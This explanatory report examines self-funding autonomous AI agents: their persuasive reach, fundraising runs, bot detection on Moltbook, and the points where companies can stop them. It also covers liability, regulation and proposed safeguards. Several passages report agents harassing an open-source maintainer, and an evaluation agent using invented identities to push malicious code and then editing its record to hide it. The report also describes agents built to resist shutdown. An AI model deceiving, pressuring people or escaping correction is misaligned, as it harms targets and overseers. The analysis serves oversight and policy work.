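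The number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each message is. Suppose an agent has 100 conversations that each move someone by 13 points, or 1,300 points in total. A post that moved each reader by a tenth of a point would need 13,000 readers to have the same total effect. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about online content generally, since exposure varies far more between messages than persuasiveness does. The shipping agent has no readers, so better arguments would make little difference yet. If people answered its posts, it could reply to each of them individually, which would be closer to the experiment.

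### A charity fundraiser run by agents

In 2025, AI Village, a project that gives agents computers and streams what they do, had four agents raise money for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* says the agents chose a charity and promoted it for about two hours a day over 30 days. They raised $1,984 in total, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release.

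Visitors helped the agents throughout by pointing out mistakes in a shared chat room, though they also asked for games, travel plans and math lessons. A later post, *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026), explains that people watching the live stream were the main source of donations. Strangers who happened to see the agents' posts probably gave much less.

The agents made basic errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors and invented an address to send it to, and a person had to explain why it would not arrive. Others typed an email's subject into the recipient field, according to a summary from AI Digest, the organization behind the project. (A model wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.) Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot before it could post an appeal. The agents also spent a lot of time writing plans and progress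 reports for each other.

The 2026 repeat used much stronger models but raised less money. The agents collected $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). This time people could not write in the chat. The agents made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

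Tekofsky warns against treating the two runs as a controlled comparison, because an AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by 2026. But if the models' ability had been the main limit in 2025, the 2026 run should have raised more. A lack of interested people better explains why it raised less.

In the first fundraiser, four agents worked 60 hours each and raised about $8 per agent per hour. That would look quite profitable next to the $1 an hour that MiniMax quotes for running its model, if the agents could have kept the money. But the models of 2025 cost more than that to run, and people who give to a health charity would not necessarily pay an agent's server bill.

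An agent that works for an established institution has an easier task. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that an AI avatar helped bring in $2 million across 50 institutions in less than a year, an average of $40,000 each. The avatar contacted donors by text and email and identified itself as AI. The people who judged it successful were fundraisers using it and the founder of the company selling it, and the total doesn't show how much the same donors would have given anyway.

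### Pressure on one person

An agent can use a public post to pressure one particular person, even if it has no following. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because the project requires the involvement of a person who understands the change. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts.

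The attack failed, and the agent later posted an apology. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, because he already knew the author was an agent and published his own account quickly. He thinks a similar attack would work today against the right person, such as someone with a secret to hide. The technology site Ars Technica also covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and then withdrew the article.

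The agent probably attacked him without being told to. Its operator came forward anonymously and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. The operator had told the agent to answer comments by itself. Its instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down and not to be an "asshole", but no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

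Activity records support the first explanation but don't prove it. Shambaugh found from the agent's public record on the code-sharing site GitHub that it published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of regular activity, day and night. A person could hardly have kept that up, so a program was almost certainly running. But the record would look the same if an operator had sent one short message at the right moment. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* still calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent.

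A second case is better documented. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given the models internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

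In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

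Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or told them not to, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond it. AISI also does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not characters in a test. But AISI kept transcripts of the runs, so this is better evidence than the matplotlib case that an agent can start such a campaign without a person suggesting it.

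Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this rate can't be generalized. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The conditions were also unusual. AISI says neither model is commercially available in the form it tested, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Both agents pressured volunteers who decide which code a project accepts, and neither needed followers or a wallet to reach them. These volunteers are easy to contact and usually have no staff to screen their messages. A single approval from one of them can affect everyone who installs the software.

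### Moving a market

Truth Terminal's promotion of GOAT is the best-known sign that an agent's posts can move a price. Later cases suggest that publicity about agents can be enough, even if the agent promotes nothing. Someone created a coin called RATHBUN one or two hours after the matplotlib story began to spread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders probably created it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that another memecoin rose by 1,800% during the excitement over Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026.

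A large percentage change in a token's price can involve little money, because a few purchases are enough to move the price of a token that hardly anyone trades. It's also unclear from these cases how much of the change came from the agent's words and how much from news coverage and traders copying each other. A researcher could isolate the effect of the words by having an agent mention tokens at random times and comparing prices just afterward with prices at other times, but some real traders would probably lose money in the experiment.

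### Telling agents from people on Moltbook

People were excited about Moltbook because they believed agents were writing the posts by themselves. Within days, accounts there had founded a religion, debated whether they were conscious and published manifestos against humanity. Li analyzed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days to find out how much of this came from people.

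Most agents on Moltbook use OpenClaw, which wakes them at fixed intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posts were with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = σ / μ

Here μ is the average time between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much those times vary. If an agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average is 4 hours, σ is about 0.7 and the CoV is about 0.18. If the intervals are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the average is the same but the CoV is about 1.4. Li counts an account with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and one with a CoV above 1.0 as influenced by a person.

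By this measure, 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were influenced by people and the rest were unclear. The percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, fewer than a fifth of the total. Shambaugh wrongly repeats the 54.8% figure as an estimate of how much activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots. Li also traced six widespread themes, including the religion, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

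The timing of posts is an imperfect clue to who decided what to write. A person can write detailed instructions for an agent that posts every four hours, and an agent that responds to news may post irregularly with no one prompting it. Li also looked for signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language, but these were not significantly related to the timing.

Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown that followed a security breach. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which fits the idea that people were actively running those accounts. But a shutdown can also create irregular timing by itself. An agent that posted ten times at four-hour intervals, stopped for 44 hours, then posted ten more times at the same intervals would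 have a CoV of about 1.5 unless the calculation left out the gap.

The number of agent accounts on Moltbook is a poor guide to the number of independent agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. A flaw in the site also let people post directly as any agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that the busiest account wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. That suggests automation, but the study did not verify that all the accounts were non-human.

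Even a post that a model certainly wrote may express the wishes of the agent's owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as closer to programmable personas than independent actors, because their owners' configuration files shape their opinions, style and topics. It also reports that people got around the site's checks to run large spam campaigns. On ordinary platforms, people worry more about agents posing as humans than about humans posing as agents, but it would be just as hard to tell who was behind a post, which would make disclosure rules for automated accounts hard to enforce.

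### Many accounts working together

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from "swarms" of coordinated AI accounts. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeat the same message, which makes them fairly easy to recognize. Agents could give each account its own personality and adapt its replies to whoever answers. Readers might then mistake the accounts for many independent people and take their agreement as evidence. The accounts could also harass journalists, politicians or academics until they withdrew from public life. The accounts' posts could also end up in the material that future AI tools rely on.

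Some parts of this argument have good support. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a model can change a stranger's opinion in a conversation, and a program can run thousands of conversations at once. In the AISI case, one agent used several identities against one person, and others picked up the accounts it left behind. On Moltbook, four accounts, coordinated to within a second, produced 32% of all comments.

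But those four accounts also show why volume can be misleading. After the site intervened, their share fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. According to an earlier analysis that Li cites, more than 93% of comments on Moltbook received no reply, and about a third of all messages duplicated popular templates. The second AI Village fundraiser did poorly despite Claude Opus's 187,270 comments. Many platforms also make accounts prove who they are, or suspend suspicious ones, as Reddit did. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such checks to become more common.

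Because changes in opinion fade over months, a single burst of messages before an election might have little effect by voting day if people saw it early. A swarm could return to the same people every week, but Hackenburg and colleagues had no data on whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect. Platforms also can't rely on AI labels to protect users, since the research Hackenburg and colleagues cite has not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

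*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms "a plausible near-future escalation" and describes their full capabilities as still emerging. It predicts that swarms in Mali will add to existing conflicts among political elites, citizen journalists, people abroad and foreign influence campaigns. It also proposes that researchers look for observable signs of swarms, such as accounts that persist, divide up tasks and adapt together, which would be an improvement on counting accounts.

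Harassment seems a more immediate danger than mass persuasion. A campaign against one journalist only has to reach that journalist, and a few dozen convincing accounts could feel like a crowd. Changing a whole country's opinion requires the attention of millions of people, who already have views and many other things to read.

### What money adds to messages

A wallet would help an agent most by letting it reach more people, since it can already write as many messages as it needs. It could pay to promote its posts or pay people to talk to it. This is conjecture, because none of the cases here involved an agent buying advertising.

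The persuasion experiments give a rough idea of what attention costs. At £12 an hour, paying a participant for a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80, so conversations with 10,000 people would cost £28,000 before any fees or model bills. They might shift opinions by 13 points that day, falling to 2 points several months later. A wealthy political campaign could afford that. An agent trying to support itself would lose money, because a ten-minute conversation would cost £2 and raise about 21 pence, which in the experiment came from a bonus the researchers had supplied.

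An agent could also hire people. Lobstar Wilde reportedly paid strangers in its token for small tasks. An agent could pay for favorable posts or attendance at a protest in the same way, but that is an extrapolation from a few odd jobs. It would have little reason to hire people to persuade others in text, since the models did better than canvassers who earned £140 an hour. Hired people would be more useful for phone calls or meetings in person, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test.

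Token rewards could be cheaper, because an agent could give its own token to a thousand followers at almost no cost. Those followers would then have the same reason to spread its posts as the owners of GOAT and LOBSTAR had. No one knows how much of the publicity for those tokens came from their owners. The value of the reward also depends on new buyers, so followers may leave when the price falls.

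Money helps an agent least when it is pressuring an individual. MJ Rathbun needed only a free blog and a GitHub account, and its operator paid for the models. The operator left it running for six days after the attack, and it became inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. If it had earned enough to pay its own bills, it could have kept publishing after the operator lost interest, and Shambaugh might have had nobody to ask to shut it down.

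## Who can stop such an agent, and who answers for it

If an agent's operator stays hidden or has lost interest, people harmed by the agent have to turn to the companies it depends on. Those companies can do a lot to stop it, even when the person responsible for the harm no longer can, but they aren't necessarily responsible themselves.

### Six points of control

| Company | What it can cut off | Example | Limit |
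|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Every model call | Anthropic said in 2025 that it had banned accounts a criminal used for extortion with Claude | No power over published weights on someone else's server |
| Server host | The whole running agent | Spore.fun's servers stop an agent after its token's value has fallen for two weeks | Copies with other hosts keep running |
| Wallet provider | Payments, if it controls the signing | Coinbase says it blocks transfers that match US sanctions lists | No power over a key it does not hold |
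| Stablecoin issuer | All transfers of its coin to or from an address | Circle froze 16 business wallets in March 2026 | No power over other coins, or over money that has already left |
| Facilitator | The x402 payments it submits | Daily payments on Base fell when Coinbase began charging for settlements | Other facilitators exist, and sellers can do the job themselves |
| Social platform | The account and its posts | Reddit suspended an AI Village agent | The agent's server and money are unaffected |

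These powers stop an agent at different speeds. If the model company closes the shipping agent's account, the next request fails and the agent can't plan a response, because the model did its planning. It continues only if the developer arranged a second model in advance. If someone freezes its money instead, it keeps running until its prepaid server time or model credit runs out, and it can use that time to look for other funds.

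X can see the agent's account, the host can see its server and Circle can see its wallet address, but none of them necessarily knows that the three belong together. A reader who complains to X about the shipping agent can name the account but probably not its host. Finding out which server to switch off will often be the hard part of stopping an agent.

### How an issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin consists of entries in a smart contract that its issuer controls. The USDC contract records how many units each address has and keeps a list of blocked addresses. To freeze an address, Circle sends a transaction that adds it to the list, and the contract then rejects any transfer of USDC to or from that address. According to Coinspeaker's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash*, the first freeze was in 2020, when the consortium then behind USDC blocked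 an address with 100,000 USDC to meet a legal requirement.

If Circle froze the shipping agent's address, the contract would reject every x402 payment the agent signed, even though the balance would still read 5,000,000 units and the private key would still produce valid signatures. Sealing the key in an enclave would not help, because the freeze applies to the coins and not to the key. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) warns that a company can lose control of its stablecoins even if it keeps its own keys and leaves nothing on an exchange.

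Almost all the value that has moved through x402 is in USDC, and Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze it. One company can therefore shut an agent out of nearly the whole market, which seriously weakens the claim that nobody can stop an agent with its own wallet. Switching to Tether's stablecoin, the other large one, would not help much, since Tether can freeze its coins too and has done so more often. Coinspeaker counts more than 2,500 addresses and about $1.6 billion frozen by Tether, compared with about 372 addresses and $110 million for Circle. An agent could hold a currency that has no issuer, but it would then have to find sellers who accept it and cope with changes in its price.

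Those totals average roughly $640,000 per address for Tether and $300,000 for Circle. The averages could include many small freezes, but an agent with a few hundred dollars is an unlikely target. Circle's policy allows a freeze when Circle judges that inaction would threaten the network's security, or when it receives a valid legal order from a US or French authority. Someone who lost five dollars is unlikely to go to court for such an order.

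Freezes can also hit the wrong people. On 23 March 2026, Circle blocked 16 addresses because of a sealed civil case in the United States. In the blog post *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*, AMLBot identified one of them as the address of a smart contract connecting Ethereum to another blockchain. Thousands of people with no part in the case used the contract, and the freeze stopped their USDC withdrawals to Ethereum. ForkLog's *ZachXBT accuses Circle of wrongfully freezing 16 wallets* reports that the blockchain investigator called it perhaps the most incompetent freeze he had seen in more than five years. Circle soon released one wallet, which held 130,966 USDC and was tied to the site Goated.com, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash*.

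Those businesses could protest a freeze, but an abandoned agent has nobody to contest one for it, so a mistaken freeze would probably last. But a freeze might bring a hidden owner forward if the balance was worth claiming.

Critics also accuse Circle of acting too slowly against thieves. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* reports that the thieves who robbed the trading platform Drift moved more than $280 million in USDC in over 100 transactions within about six hours. An earlier headline on the same site gave $230 million. An issuer that waits for a court order will usually be too late to catch a thief. It has a better chance with a self-funding agent, because the agent must keep some money available for next month's bills.

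### Why some developers give up control

Some developers see these points of control as a defect. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who had deployed agents on blockchains and in secure enclaves. Most were developers, founders or researchers, and many worked at companies that sell decentralized computing. The study also draws on ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit, with speakers including Vitalik Buterin.

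Developers built self-sovereign agents mainly because they distrusted people. One said that traders trust an agent with its own private key because no human can "dump" its tokens, meaning sell them all and leave. Another wanted to prove to depositors that nobody had tampered with the agent holding their money. Others objected to the power of centralized companies, or liked the idea of an agent that carries out a group's decisions without waiting for someone to sign a transaction. As Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out, a self-sovereign agent need not be rogue, and these builders mostly wanted agents that would follow their rules more reliably than people do.

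One participant went further and said that AIs don't trick people the way humans do. That claim was doubtful in 2025 and looks more doubtful now, because an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer.

The central dilemma is that an enclave also shuts out a developer who wants to correct the agent's mistakes. One participant recalled attackers filling a Spore.fun agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. An off-switch would help in such cases, but everyone who relies on the agent would then have to trust whoever controls the switch. Another participant said it was technically very difficult to prove that an agent had shut down for good and would not restart elsewhere.

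Participants also worried that nobody can punish an agent. It has no body and no legal standing, and a penalty may not change what it does next. One developer thought his team was legally responsible for whatever its agent did because the team kept the agent running, even though the team had not launched the coin associated with it.

The builders had given up less control than their ideal suggested. The developer who said his team could not get into its agent's email or Twitter account also described a system of keys or votes that governs updates, and reported the Spore.fun off-switch. Three participants said people could disable agents by withdrawing support such as model access. One of them said most current agents would collapse if that happened.

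The sample was small, and Hu and colleagues recruited many participants through earlier ones, so the participants may know each other and hold similar opinions. The interviews are good evidence of why enthusiasts build such agents, but not of how common the agents are or what people who have lost money to one would say about off-switches.

### How responsibility disperses

If an agent does harm, everyone involved can blame someone else. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) divide the technology under an agent into layers and ask who could answer for the agent at each one. A cable company carries encrypted traffic that it cannot read. The computers that maintain a blockchain process any valid transaction. The owner of a rented machine cannot look inside the enclave running on it, because the manufacturer designed the enclave to prevent that. The top layer is the agent, which nobody can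 sue because it is not a legal person.

They compare this to the "problem of many hands", political theorist Dennis Thompson's name for harm that many people in an organization contribute to without any one of them being clearly to blame. Here the contributors are separate companies and volunteers who may never have heard of each other. Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the technology resists interference. An agent on an ordinary cloud server scores low on this scale however capable its model is, so a more capable agent is not automatically harder to stop.

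Their conclusion that accountability "systematically evaporates" is too strong, because it doesn't separate being unable to stop an agent from not knowing which agent to stop. A machine's owner who cannot see what an enclave is doing can still switch the machine off, but he has no reason to if he doesn't know that the agent inside is the one people are complaining about. Validators, the computers that add transactions to a blockchain, also have some power to intervene. On Ethereum, a validator can leave a transaction out of its own block, contrary to Hu and Rong's claim that validators cannot selectively censor without breaking the rules, though another validator will probably include it later.

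Their main example is Spore.fun, which they call nearly as sovereign as an agent can be. They say that even its developers cannot terminate its agents, but both their earlier study of Spore.fun and the interviews describe an off-switch.

The argument is stronger against audits and advance approval. An auditor needs to see inside a system, and enclaves are designed to prevent that. Advance approval requires a point at which developers must ask permission, but anyone can put a program on these networks without asking. Hu and Rong therefore suggest looking for economic leverage, since even a sealed agent needs computing power and usually a market for its tokens. They also suggest that several parties acting together might stop an agent that none of them could stop alone.

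An agent's profits can also help identify who is responsible for it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) repeats the argument about dispersal, but notes that people put agents on this infrastructure mainly to earn money. The owner keeps the controlling keys, sets the goal and collects the surplus, which makes the owner an obvious person to sue for losses. The paper's subject is a harder case, an agent that keeps running after its owner has died.

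### Who might have to pay

Suppose the 40 people who lost money to the pyramid contract in Marino and Juels's example want their $400 back. The agent's owner had told it to grow its holdings and never mentioned a pyramid scheme.

The owner is the obvious person to sue. According to Qu and colleagues, the law does not treat AI software as an independent legal actor, and liability usually falls on developers, deployers or operators. The owner could argue that nobody would have foreseen the scheme. The depositors could reply that giving an agent money, an open-ended instruction and no limits was careless. This reply also works against an owner who has deliberately locked himself out, because he chose to give up control.

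It is less clear whether the company that made the model can be held liable. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in Florida, where a federal judge refused to dismiss a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the developers were liable. Those developers had offered the chatbot to the public themselves, whereas a model company may know nothing about the scaffold that calls its model. A laboratory that published its model's weights would be even further removed.

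The host and the social platform are harder to hold liable, at least until someone tells them about the scheme. In the United States, federal law also gives platforms broad protection from liability for what their users post.

The depositors' case gets harder if the agent that harmed them is a copy of a copy. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent's descendants may change so much that courts can't meaningfully trace a harmful act to a particular person. They discuss giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, so that the agent itself could be sued or fined and required to carry insurance or post a bond. But they warn that owners could use full personhood to avoid liability. They would rather let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and still hold liable the people who materially enabled or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

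The second part of that proposal matters because the pyramid contract paid the agent only $100, so seizing all of it would return just 25 cents for each dollar lost. The other $300 went to the 60 earlier depositors as profit. If the agent had already spent its share on a server, there would be nothing to seize. A bond would help, but its size is hard to set in advance because losses grow with the number of depositors. With 10,000 depositors in the same proportions, the losses would be $40,000.

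Qu and colleagues doubt that liability would deter everyone, because some people will release agents anonymously or not care about the law. But most laws fail to deter everyone, and many of the people who build these agents have companies and reputations to protect. The developer who considered his team legally responsible had evidently thought about the risk.

Not every expensive mistake raises these questions. Noda's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* treats that agent's mistaken transfer as a warning about autonomous trading, but the agent gave away tokens from its own wallet. If anyone had a claim, it was probably the agent's creator, who might have tried to recover the tokens from the recipient.

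### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, the clearest new rules apply to stablecoin issuers. The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, restricts who may issue payment stablecoins and requires issuers to have the technical ability to obey lawful orders to freeze or seize the coins. Circle's freeze function is therefore a legal requirement as well as a design choice. On 21 October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, issued its final rule under the act, which takes effect on 18 January 2027. The rule covers matters such as reserves, redemption and capital. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate rules, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*.

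Those separate rules matter most for agents. According to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026), they were still only proposals in early November, as were the requirements for issuers to identify their customers. Even strict checks on an issuer's customers might not identify an agent, because an agent usually gets its USDC from its owner, a reader or another agent.

Identity checks for people who rent servers have made less progress. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, and for foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that included both, and also required US cloud companies to check the identities of their own foreign customers. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The proposed identity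 checks were also based on a 2021 order, so they did not automatically lapse, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Hosting companies still run their own checks, often to prevent fraud, and largely decide for themselves how strict to be.

The proposal would have fit this case imperfectly anyway. Its reporting duty concerned large training runs, and the shipping agent rents a $5 server. The identity check could have applied to that server, but only if the customer was foreign. Because an agent has no nationality, the host would have had to find out who was behind it, and that requirement would have been the most useful part of the rule here.

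Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest must also disclose its use, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The shipping agent's replies to readers would probably fall under the first duty, and some of its news summaries under the second. If its developer approved every summary, she might not have to label them. Both duties fall on a provider or user of the system, so regulators may struggle to fine anyone if an abandoned agent breaks them.

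Platforms can demand more. In its developer policy, X has long asked the operators of automated accounts to state what the account is and who is responsible for it. That would answer most of Shambaugh's questions if operators complied. But this is hard to enforce because a platform first has to recognize that an account is automated. On Moltbook, where every user was supposed to be an agent, Li's timing test gave unclear results for about 30% of the accounts.

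### Proposed safeguards

Spending caps are the most widely available safeguard, but they protect the owner's money much more than they protect other people. Publishing a pyramid contract may cost only a small network fee, well under a $5 limit, and the cap doesn't limit the deposits that follow. Restricting the agent to a list of approved contracts addresses this better than lowering the cap, but it also rules out some of the open-ended work people want such agents to do.

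Several projects would give each agent an identity and a record of its behavior. Hu and colleagues describe "Know Your Agent", a proposal under which a network could restrict or remove agents with poor reputations. The main difficulty is that reputations can be faked, typically for less than a cent in the registry that Xiong and colleagues studied. An agent with a bad record may also be able to register again.

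A registry would be more useful if each entry identified a person. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* argues that standards for agents should share a principle of "verifiable human delegation", so that others can check who authorized an agent to act. People with something to hide won't volunteer for this, so it would work only if sellers and hosts refused agents without a verified person behind them. But x402 appeals to sellers partly because buyers need no account.

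Marino and Juels want evaluators to test models' blockchain skills before release. These tests could give some warning, particularly if a model hid transactions without being asked. But writing and publishing a smart contract is ordinary programming, so nearly every good coding model would pass, and a company could hardly withhold a model for having skills that customers pay for. The tests also wouldn't cover anything a developer adds later, such as a wallet or an instruction to survive.

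An off-switch in a smart contract would deal with the pyramid scheme directly, but Hu and colleagues object that it brings back the human control such systems are meant to remove. One of their participants suggested a compromise in which a group of people could freeze an agent together. If each person independently has a 5% chance of having their key stolen and a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, a switch that needs three of five people has about a 0.1% chance of being controlled by a thief and a 6% chance of being unavailable. Both risks are much lower than with one person.

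That addresses much of the worry about trusting a single person, but it doesn't force anyone to include a switch. A fraudster would leave it out, and an agent that wrote its own contract might fail to include one. A wallet provider could refuse to publish contracts without a switch, but only for wallets whose signing it controls. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues more broadly that blockchains do not solve prompt injection or legal responsibility, so controls outside the blockchain are also needed.

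Regulators could also watch for addresses that make unusually many payments, since most agent payments are too small to stand out by value, but the number of payments is a poor guide to danger. The shipping agent makes about 4,300 payments a month if it buys a page every ten minutes, and the 337 lnpay wallets made an average of about 94,000 each while mostly moving one operator's money in a circle. An alarm set at 1,000 payments a month would flag both but miss an agent that pays for its own server once a month.

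Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how programs acquire resources. A host might notice a customer that grows from one server to 33 in 25 days, as EternalSeedBox did in simulation. But a successful new company can grow just as quickly, and if the program's copies were on different hosts' servers, each host would see one ordinary customer. The hosts could compare records, but they would have to share details of many customers who have nothing to do with agents.
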